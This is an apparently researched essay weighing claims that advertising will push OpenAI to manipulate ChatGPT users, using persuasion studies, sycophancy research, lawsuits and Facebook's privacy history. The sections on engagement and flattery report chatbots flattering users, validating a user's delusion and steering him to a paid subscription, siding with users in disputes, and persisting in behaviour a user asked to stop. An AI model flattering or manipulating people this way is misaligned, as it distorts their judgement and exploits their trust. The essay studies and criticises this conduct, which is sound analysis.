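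In a 2025 debate experiment, Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and education. According to Maier and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 was then roughly 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters. Because this compares GPT-4 using personal data with people, the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person.

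The book experiment also offers a hint about the effect of personalisation. The chatbots were 65 percentage points more likely to tie a sponsored book to the reader's own tastes than to do this for other books. After allowing for the chatbots' other tactics, Salvi and colleagues estimate that doing this for every sponsored book and no others would make readers about 12 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than treating all the books alike. But the experiment didn't control when the chatbots personalised, and they may have done so more with people who had already shown an interest. They also used what people had said in the current conversation, as contextual ads do.

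Larger studies of political persuasion have found that personalisation adds little. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%, while personalisation mattered much less. Velez and colleagues also describe political microtargeting, or choosing messages to suit particular voters, as having modest effects. In one study they mention, messages changed opinions on basic income with or without targeting, but clearly changed views on an immigration policy only with targeting.

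The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because most of these studies test what Calo called the right pitch, not the right ad. They keep the aim fixed, such as winning support for a policy, and measure whether different wording works better on different people. But choosing which product to show could also raise sales a good deal, without any change in wording. An advertiser could show a bed instead of a car loan to a woman who has just moved into her own flat. So the weak results for tailored messages don't show that an archive of conversations would be of little use to advertisers.

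Showing that ads based on an archive of ChatGPT conversations raise sales would not prove manipulation. A woman who buys a bed after seeing such an ad may simply need one, and none of these experiments could distinguish that from manipulation.

These experiments also used much less intimate information than OpenAI holds. Tang and colleagues had their chatbot build a profile of each user's interests and personality, but from no more than half an hour of conversation, mostly about tasks the researchers had set. Everyone who saw ads saw personalised ones, so the study can't show what the profile added. Velez and colleagues came closer to using an archive by asking people who already used AI to bring a summary of themselves written by their usual chatbot. Participants could bring one whether or not the experiment's chatbot argued with them, so this study can't isolate the effect of the data either.

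Age, education and political party are weak clues to what will persuade a particular person. Knowing about her divorce or months of bad sleep might be much more useful, or might add little to what she says when she asks for a mattress. Hitzig's claim that the archive of conversations creates a special potential for manipulation depends on such details being much more useful, and there is not yet good experimental evidence on whether they are.

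### Labelled ads below the answer

No published experiment appears to have measured what people buy after seeing labelled ads below a chatbot's answers. The main study of real ChatGPT ads is an audit by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, which Pouryousef and colleagues call the only audit of deployed chatbot ads they know of. It collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online, and found them clearly separated from the answers. The ads generally promoted companies rather than particular products. The audit used simulated users, so it could not measure whether the ads persuaded people.

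*LLMAdBench* (2026) is a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbots' answers. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) asked people to imagine a version of ChatGPT with ads in various formats and to rate how absorbing, frustrating or worthwhile the experience was. Such ratings help a company avoid annoying its users, but they are a poor guide to manipulation. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the people whose GPT-4o answers had unlabelled ads woven into them gave the answers the highest ratings.

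The closest evidence on influence comes from the version of the book experiment in which the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In that version, 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A labelled ad in a box below the answer would probably have less influence, because the sponsored book was unlabelled and stood at the top of the chatbot's own recommendations.

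In the same experiment, adding a label and a warning to a persuasive chatbot lowered the share of sponsored choices by about 6 percentage points, while removing the instruction to persuade lowered it by about 34. This rough comparison suggests that OpenAI's answer independence rule protects users far more than its labelling does, and that clearer labels would be a poor substitute if OpenAI ever weakened the rule.

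OpenAI promises that ChatGPT's answers will stay "independent and unbiased", but this promise doesn't cover the wording of the ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how other companies already bring ads closer to the conversation. Google can place them within its AI-written search summaries. Microsoft puts them below the answers of its Copilot chatbot, but introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains how the ad relates to the conversation. OpenAI's system writes a neutral introduction for each ad. If it instead used what the user had said to promote the product, the ad could keep its label and its place below the answer while working more like the persuasive chatbots in the book experiment.

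Outside researchers would struggle to measure how much using people's past chats increases clicks on ordinary labelled ads. Suppose 1% of people click on an ad chosen from the current conversation, and also using their past chats raises this to 1.1%. By a standard rule of thumb, each group in the test needs 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² people, where p is the click rate and d is the difference the test should detect. That is 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001², or about 158,000 people per group. Salvi and colleagues had about 400 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and could run the larger test on a tiny fraction of them.

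## Engagement, flattery and dependence

OpenAI did set a target for daily users. In April 2025 it released a flattering version of ChatGPT after tests showed that people came back to it more often. Hitzig's claim that this kind of optimisation makes people dependent has weaker support. Most of the evidence also predates ads in ChatGPT, which began in February 2026.

### The report on daily users

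Hitzig doesn't name the report she relies on, but it is probably a New York Times investigation from November 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for it. In early 2023, OpenAI began using an outside company to track its audience. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial because researchers there had cared about impressive demonstrations, not how many people used them. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

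In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo of goals, which included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

The target is therefore well documented. Hitzig is guessing when she says flattery is "likely" the means. The article describes no order to make ChatGPT more flattering, but it does describe OpenAI choosing a flattering version over its own staff's objections, partly because that version did well at bringing users back.

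### How training on approval produces flattery

After a model has learned from vast amounts of text, OpenAI trains it further by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

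One user mockingly asked the updated model whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. With invented scores, two possible answers to that question compare like this:

| Answer | Quality | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This will probably fail" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
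| "This has potential" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than a third of the total. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering chatbot. OpenAI believes its changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.

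OpenAI still had a chance to stop the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tried several versions on small groups of users, who preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and validated people too readily. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had liked the model. It later called this "the wrong call". Anthropic, where Hitzig now works, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

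OpenAI released HH to everyone on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after many complaints. It went back to a version from March that Altman also considered too flattering, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block its launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to regret being flattered, but it would still reward flattery if they go on enjoying it for months.

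GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated people less and resisted delusional ideas more. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT found that it handled simulated crises significantly better but still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

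### What flattery does to judgement and trust

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer behaved badly in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

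According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other models between March and August of that year. OpenAI has released several models since then, so the study's 51% figure is a poor guide to how much ChatGPT flatters people now.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how far the flattering replies moved people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical replies.

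| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Likelihood of asking again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as coming from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Flattery also raised trust in the AI by 6% to 9%. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. People described the flattering chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one, so many of them didn't realise it was flattering them.

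These are large effects for a single conversation, but the comparison exaggerates them. According to Cheng and colleagues, the critical chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would want to return to a chatbot like that. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how many users a company would lose by making its chatbot balanced instead of flattering. The experiments also measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did. OpenAI's test of HH measured actual returns, but the company hasn't published the numbers.

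### Heavy use and dependence

OpenAI and MIT began studying heavy use together in late 2024. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited another 981 people to use it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation could arise because heavy use harms people or because lonely and troubled people use ChatGPT more.

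*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, describes a smaller trial that did assign people at random. Its 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chats had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. This is evidence against the simple claim that talking to a chatbot isolates people, but it doesn't rule out modest harm. If the groups were equal, each had about 90 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations but not much less. Three weeks is also a short time for dependence to develop.

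Researchers don't agree on how to measure dependence either. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that those who felt dependent used chatbots more often and responded more to validation. But existing questionnaires on AI dependence didn't match participants' own reports of whether they were dependent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a demanding definition of dependence, which includes intense craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. It cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Hitzig makes the milder claim that optimising for daily use "can make users feel more dependent on AI for support". This may apply to many more people. The claim is plausible, but nobody has shown it by randomly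 assigning people a more or less flattering chatbot for several months and then taking it away.

A version of the last step happened by accident in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o and some of its users protested that the newer model was cold. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). The protests show that a small group who had picked the older model for its personality was strongly attached to it.

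### Psychiatric cases

Hitzig also mentions psychiatrists who have documented "chatbot psychosis". A case report describes one patient in detail, including earlier illness, drugs, sleep and the order of events. It can show that a chatbot was involved in a delusion and suggest how, but it can't show how common this is or whether the patient would have become ill anyway.

Journalists' collections of cases have the same limits and usually less medical detail. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many would have had a crisis that year for other reasons, and some of them would have talked to ChatGPT during it.

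OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate suggests how many people may be at risk, but it doesn't show the cause, because OpenAI didn't compare these users with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that chatbots may interact with existing mental health problems, for example by encouraging delusions. But some of the people in these cases had no known history of illness, including Allan Brooks, according to the lawsuit against OpenAI that Tech Justice Law (2025) published.

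### The lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

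The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent findings. Each complaint gives one side's case, and no court has ruled on them yet. The incidents may also all predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and pointed to parental controls and break reminders. It conceded that no system can be perfect.

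The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, makes the most specific allegation about motive. It alleges that ChatGPT flatters people to prolong conversations, which gives OpenAI more training data and draws users into more expensive subscriptions. It cites the example of Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to develop it, and he immediately bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

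In a similar private suit, a woman repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its answers with questions and suggestions, but it kept going back to them, according to the complaint described in NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Chat logs like these are good evidence of what ChatGPT did, but they can't show why OpenAI built it that way.

In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for internal records about its advertising and how it keeps users engaged, according to Harvey (2026), *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI says it is cooperating. If the records show staff weighing flattery against advertising income, they would be better evidence for Hitzig's argument than anything now public.

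### What ads add to the incentive

None of this required advertising, since sycophancy, the target for daily users and the first lawsuits all came before the ads, and Florida's theory relies entirely on data and subscriptions. A company that sells access to a chatbot can profit directly from users' attachment to it. Replika, an app for making AI friends, once ran on OpenAI's technology. When it began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

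Ads, however, change what OpenAI gains from each message. A subscriber pays the same whether they send ten messages a month or a thousand, and OpenAI spends more on computing to answer the extra messages. Subscriptions therefore give it a reason to keep people attached enough to go on paying, but not to keep them talking. Free users' messages also used to cost OpenAI money without earning any, unless they led to a subscription, but now it can earn money by showing ads with some of them.

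OpenAI might earn roughly $5.30 a year from showing ads to a free user. The average user sent about 26 messages a week in mid-2025, and Evertune found ads in about 13% of responses. If that rate held for everyday use, a free user would see about 176 ads a year. The estimate assumes that users click on 1% of those ads and that OpenAI earns $3 per click. A Go subscription brings in $96 a year, about as much as 18 such users. OpenAI therefore has more reason to turn any one person into a subscriber than to show them more ads, and ads matter mainly because so many people will never subscribe.

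The extra conversations that flattery produces may not carry ads themselves. OpenAI keeps ads away from chats about mental health, so someone who talks to ChatGPT about loneliness until two in the morning should see none. OpenAI benefits if that person is still using ChatGPT a week later, when they want to buy a mattress.

Users who have come to depend on a chatbot may also have confided more in it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's chats with AI companions, found that participants expressed dependence after they had described their problems and received support. Some then kept bringing new troubles to the chatbot. Personalised ads could draw on this longer record of someone's troubles. The study rests on a close reading of a few people's chats, so it can illustrate this cycle but can't show how common it is.

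It is less certain that trust in ChatGPT carries over to the ads below its answers. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured trust in the AI's advice, and a label may be enough for people to distinguish the ads from that advice. But flattery could help an advertiser even if nobody trusts the ad. Suppose the woman in Chicago has decided to spend $600 on a mattress and asks ChatGPT whether it would be silly to spend $850. A sycophantic model tells her that she has had a terrible year and deserves it, and a labelled ad for an $850 mattress appears underneath. ChatGPT had no access to the ad and didn't name the brand, so OpenAI has kept its rule of answer independence. OpenAI listed "urging impulsive actions" among the faults of its April 2025 update.

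There is no sign so far that ads have made ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, its most notoriously sycophantic model, on 13 February 2026, four days after the ads began. But few people still used GPT-4o, so the company lost little by retiring it.

### The rule on time spent

In January 2026, an opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) described OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent as harder to keep than its promises about data. OpenAI still states this promise on its help page, and its reminders to take breaks are consistent with it.

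The rule has never covered return visits. In August 2025, six months before the ads, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It also said it paid attention to whether they "return daily, weekly, or monthly", because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. So the target of 5% more daily users didn't break the rule, even though more daily users will usually mean more total time spent. For example, someone who switches from one half-hour session a week to five minutes a day spends 35 minutes a week instead of 30.

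OpenAI has a point about usefulness, since people also come back to a good dictionary. But OpenAI can't tell from return visits alone whether a chatbot helps people or flatters them, and in the test of HH, people returned more often to the flattering version. OpenAI could find out by asking people some weeks later whether the chatbot's advice had turned out well.

The rule also costs an advertising business like OpenAI's little revenue. A social network earns more the longer people scroll, but OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes its ads as most valuable when people are close to a decision, such as what to buy or where to go. To reach people at those moments, OpenAI needs them to be in the habit of asking ChatGPT first, and a short visit every day builds that habit at least as well as a long one. OpenAI could keep its promise about time and still have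 a strong commercial reason to make people rely on ChatGPT.

Outsiders can test whether advertising leads OpenAI to make ChatGPT more flattering. They could give ChatGPT the same set of Reddit disputes every few months, on free accounts with ads and on paid accounts without them. If it began to side with users more often only on the free accounts, advertising would be the likely cause, provided both kinds of account ran the same model.

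## The comparison with Facebook

Hitzig's only historical evidence that advertising leads companies to weaken their rules is Facebook. She says it promised users control over their data and a vote on policy, then dropped both. Her account of the events is largely accurate, but it is harder to show that advertising caused them, especially in her two examples.

### Votes that could not bind the company

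In February 2009, Facebook users protested a change to the site's terms of use. Facebook (2009) responded by letting them comment and vote on the documents that governed the site. A vote would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users took part. Later policy changes would go to a vote only if they attracted enough comments, more than 7,000 according to Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* Facebook exempted product launches, so it could introduce a new kind of ad without consulting users, provided the ad complied with the documents.

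Facebook held three votes. The 2009 figures below come from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* and EPIC's *Facebook Gets Ready to Adopt Terms of Service* (2009). The 2012 figures come from Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) and *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) by Schrage, Facebook's head of communications and policy.

| Vote | Active users | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Votes cast | Turnout | Outcome |
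| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | Facebook adopted the new terms, which about 75% of voters supported |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | Facebook disregarded the result |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 | 0.07% | Facebook adopted its changes, which 88% of voters opposed |

The December 2012 changes abolished the votes. Only 79,731 people supported the changes, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012), but turnout would have had to be about 450 times as high for the result to be binding. The Associated Press (2009) reported that Facebook said after the first vote that it would consider lowering the threshold, but it never did. Researchers were already calling the system "democracy theatre" in 2009, according to ITPro's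 *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

Hitzig is right that Facebook took the votes away, but they had never given users real power. The voting system also didn't prevent the privacy changes she mentions next. Facebook made those in December 2009, while the system was in force, without holding a vote on them.

### The December 2009 privacy changes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, describes the changes in its complaint, *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012). Facebook began treating each user's name, profile picture, gender, list of friends, networks and followed pages as public, overriding the choices of people who had hidden them. For example, about 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile, but those apps could now see the public parts.

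Facebook made every user click through a notice called the Privacy Wizard, which promised "more control of your information". The notice said that some details, such as a person's name and current city, would be public. It also let people keep their old settings for ten kinds of information, including photos and birthdays. But according to the FTC, it didn't make clear that their old settings for other information, such as the friend list, no longer applied. A stranger or an employer could then look through a user's friend list and guess the user's sexual orientation or politics.

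Hitzig is right that Facebook presented these changes as giving users more control and that the changes made private information public. But in the text that DT Next carried, she also writes that the FTC "found" this, which it did not. When the FTC announced the settlement in November 2011, it said that a complaint "is not a finding or ruling" and that settling is not an admission. Facebook expressly denied liability, which, according to the FTC, was part of the reason one commissioner, Thomas Rosch, voted against the final order in August 2012. No court decided whether Facebook had broken the law, though there is little doubt about what users saw, because the complaint quotes the wizard and attaches screenshots.

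### The 2012 order and the $5 billion penalty

The fifth of the complaint's eight counts is the most relevant to ChatGPT. Facebook had assured users that it gave advertisers no names or other information about the people who clicked on ads. The FTC alleged that from at least September 2008 until May 2010, Facebook often gave advertisers the ID number of a user who clicked. An advertiser could use the number to look up the person's profile and then link that person to the traits the ad had targeted. In the FTC's example, the advertiser could learn a named man's age, that he was attracted to men, and which prescription drug he had liked on Facebook.

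In July 2010, six weeks after the alleged leak ended, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that advertisers received only "aggregate and anonymous data". OpenAI now makes almost the same promise. Nobody has reported that OpenAI passes user IDs to advertisers, but advertisers could learn similar, less precise information from the labels they add to their links.

The 2012 order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. It also required the company to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy choices, and to have an outside auditor check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. It imposed no fine, but Facebook could face penalties if it broke the order.

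In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the FTC's earlier order. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had kept giving apps data about their users' friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a warning about this from its main privacy page. In April 2014 it promised to stop the sharing, but the sharing allegedly continued until at least June 2018. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had asked people for their phone numbers as a security measure without telling them that it also used the numbers for advertising. The penalty was not for the December 2009 changes. This case also ended in a settlement. The penalty equalled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

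### Whether advertising was the cause

The best evidence for Hitzig's explanation comes from the 2019 case. The FTC alleged that Facebook often decided whether to enforce its rules on apps based on whether it benefited financially. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), internal documents showed that Facebook let apps collect excessive data if they spent more than a certain amount on ads, and cut off those that spent less. If that is accurate, advertising money directly determined whether Facebook applied a rule that protected users.

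Chopra also pointed to the timing. When Facebook filed for its stock market listing in February 2012, it promised investors that it would succeed on mobile phones. It needed app developers to do so, and their apps kept people active on Facebook, which brought in advertising income. Within months of the listing, Facebook made it harder for users to find out how to stop sharing data with apps. Chopra called the violations "a direct result" of Facebook's advertising business, a view he gave as a dissenting commissioner and not on behalf of the FTC.

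Srinivasan (2019), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, shows that Facebook's interest in tracking people for ads began well before it went public. In its 2004 privacy policy, Facebook promised not to use cookies to collect private information. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which let it track what users did on other companies' websites. Within days, 50,000 people signed a petition against Beacon. The retailer Overstock pulled out, and Facebook let users opt out and later shut Beacon down.

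The Like button, which Facebook introduced in 2010, gave it another way to collect such data. When someone opened a page with the button on it, their browser contacted Facebook even if they never clicked it. Facebook said repeatedly that it didn't use this information to target ads, but in June 2014 it announced that it would.

Srinivasan argues that competition explains the difference. Advertising always gave Facebook a reason to track people, but while MySpace and other rivals were strong, angry users could leave. By 2014 most of those rivals had gone. On her account, the business model led Facebook to break its promise only once competition had weakened.

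In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta, Facebook's parent company, holds a monopoly. The case concerned Meta's power today and not in the past, as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains, so the ruling doesn't refute Srinivasan's history. The judge also held that the FTC hadn't shown that ads made Facebook or Instagram worse for users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions*. He reasoned that an attractive and relevant ad burdens the user much less than a poor one. His reasoning supports the general case for well-targeted ads, but it doesn't show whether advertising led Facebook to break its privacy promises.

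The pursuit of growth explains the December 2009 changes better than advertising does. Facebook said it wanted to make people easier to find among its 350 million users, according to the law firm Hunton. That explanation was convenient for Facebook, but it fits the facts. Facebook didn't need to make information public to use it for ads, because its privacy policy already let it choose ads using details people had hidden from other users. A social network funded by subscriptions would also have wanted its members to find each other.

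In May 2010 a reporter asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, how the privacy controversy affected revenue. He replied that people inside the company did not recognise the idea that money was the motive. He would be expected to say so, and more users do eventually bring in more advertising income. But Facebook had profit margins of about 30% in both 2009 and 2010, so it was not desperate for money.

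Srinivasan sees the voting system as an obstacle that Facebook had to remove before it could track people for ads. The timing fits, since the votes ended 18 months before the June 2014 announcement. But a vote needed 300 million participants, so it was a weak obstacle and could at most have embarrassed the company.

Weak enforcement also contributed. Facebook claimed to have discussed the December 2009 changes with regulators, including the FTC, before making them, according to the Associated Press' *Privacy watchdog files complaint against Facebook* (2009). The privacy group EPIC complained to the FTC that same month, but the settlement came almost two years later. Once the order was in force, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy programme during the years of the alleged violations. Chopra doubted that firms in its position have the right incentives.

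In June 2012, when Facebook first suggested reconsidering the votes, Schrage cited the FTC settlement in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* as part of a "new layer of accountability". By the end of that year, Facebook had abolished the votes and, according to the FTC, removed the warning about apps.

Advertising therefore seems to have been a cause of what Facebook did with apps, phone numbers and the Like button, none of which Hitzig mentions. It is less clear that advertising caused the two changes she does mention, because growth and the lack of anyone able to stop Facebook explain them about as well.

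### Facebook then and OpenAI now

The two companies differ in ways that make the comparison stronger on some points and weaker on others:

| | Facebook, about 2009 to 2012 | OpenAI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Profiles, friend lists and posts, mostly meant for other people | Private conversations |
| Main promises | Users control who sees their data; advertisers don't learn who they are | Ads don't influence answers; advertisers don't see chats |
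| Paid version without ads | No | Yes |
| Finances | Profit of $606 million in 2010, with most income from ads | About $8 billion of cash burned in 2025, with most income from other sources |
| Competition | Rivals fading, and users tied to the site by their friends | Strong rivals, and users can switch on their own |
| Legal oversight | No FTC order until 2012 | State lawsuits and a subpoena; European privacy law |
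| Control | Zuckerberg, through special voting shares | A board appointed by a non-profit foundation |
| Stock market listing | Filed in February 2012 | Filed by June 2026 |

Because the two companies hold different data, Facebook's December 2009 changes are a poor guide to what OpenAI might do. Facebook gained from making information public because people use a social network to find each other, while OpenAI would gain nothing by publishing anyone's chats. The Like button and the phone numbers are closer parallels, because Facebook used data for ads after giving people a different reason for collecting it. OpenAI could do the same with the purchases it learns about through advertisers' tracking code, or with the medical records that some users have connected to ChatGPT. There is no evidence that it has used either to choose ads.

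OpenAI used old chats for ads from the first day. In one count of its 2012 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook had acted unfairly by applying new privacy rules, without users' informed consent, to information it had already collected. Someone could make a similar case about what people told ChatGPT before February 2026. It would be weaker, since Facebook had overridden its users' specific choices, while OpenAI lets people switch off the use of past chats. The Facebook case also ended in a settlement, so no court tested the argument.

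If Srinivasan is right about competition, OpenAI should find it harder than Facebook did to get away with breaking its promises. People who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, while those who leave ChatGPT lose only their old chats and what it remembers about them. Being able to leave would protect users less if rivals adopted similar ads. *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (Olson, 2026) reports that Google was preparing to put ads in its own chatbot.

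OpenAI's finances make Hitzig's warning more plausible. Facebook was comfortably profitable when it overrode its users' settings in 2009, whereas OpenAI is under pressure to find new income. Paid subscriptions relieve some of it, but most users pay nothing. OpenAI also filed to go public within about four months of launching ads. If Chopra is right that the need to impress investors contributed to Facebook's violations, the period around OpenAI's listing is an obvious time to watch for changes to its rules.

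OpenAI's structure could in principle protect users better than Facebook's, where nobody could outvote Zuckerberg. Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside profit, and a non-profit foundation appoints its board. But this structure gives users no say in how the company uses their chats, and the mission is broad enough that the board might well decide advertising serves it by paying for free access.

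Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications when the ads launched, had previously run the Facebook app. She took charge of it in 2019, after most of the events in the FTC's two cases, so her career is weak evidence that OpenAI will repeat them. She also no longer has day-to-day control. She went on medical leave in April 2026 and became a part-time adviser in July, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026).

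### What one precedent can support

Facebook's history shows that a company funded by ads can make clear promises about privacy and break them, even under a government order. It doesn't show how likely this is, because Hitzig picked a company that had broken its promises. A fair estimate would require a list of ad-funded companies that made such promises, chosen without knowing which ones kept them.

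Google's record is more mixed. In 2016 it dropped a promise to get people's consent before combining browsing data from its DoubleClick advertising network with information that identified them. But in 2017 it said it would stop scanning Gmail messages to personalise ads, which it had done since the service began in 2004. Gmail still carried ads, but Google chose them using other information.

Gmail is in some ways a closer precedent for ChatGPT than Facebook is, because Google scanned private emails to choose ads on a free service. When Google stopped doing this in 2017, it said the change would bring free Gmail into line with the version it sold to businesses, which suggests that paying customers can sometimes improve the rules for everyone else. OpenAI also sells to businesses. But Google could stop using emails for ads without losing much, because it also had people's searches, locations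 and YouTube histories. OpenAI knows its users mainly through their chats, so it would lose much more if it stopped using them for ads.

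## How ChatGPT's advertising rules have changed since launch

Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles and warned that later ones might not. In almost ten months of running ads, OpenAI has kept its central promises, as far as outsiders can tell, but it has loosened most of the narrower limits it set at launch.

Whether a change breaks a promise depends partly on the promise's wording. In January and February, OpenAI promised, without a time limit, that ads would always be clearly labeled, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that people would always have a way to avoid ads. Other limits applied only "to start" or "during our test", and OpenAI wrote that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". A change breaks a promise if it contradicts one made without a time limit, and stretches a promise if it fits the wording but leaves users with less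 protection than they could reasonably have expected.

### The rules at launch and now

The launch column below combines the principles OpenAI published on 16 January with its 9 February announcement. The next column comes mostly from an October copy of OpenAI's help page.

| Rule | At launch | Latest version | Effect on the promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Always clear | Same | Held |
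| Answers | Ads don't influence them | Same | Held |
| Privacy of chats | Advertisers don't see them | Same, except for messages a user sends to an advertiser | Held |
| Avoiding ads | Pay for a higher tier, or accept fewer free messages | Same, but the free option also removes some tools | Held, at a higher cost to free users |
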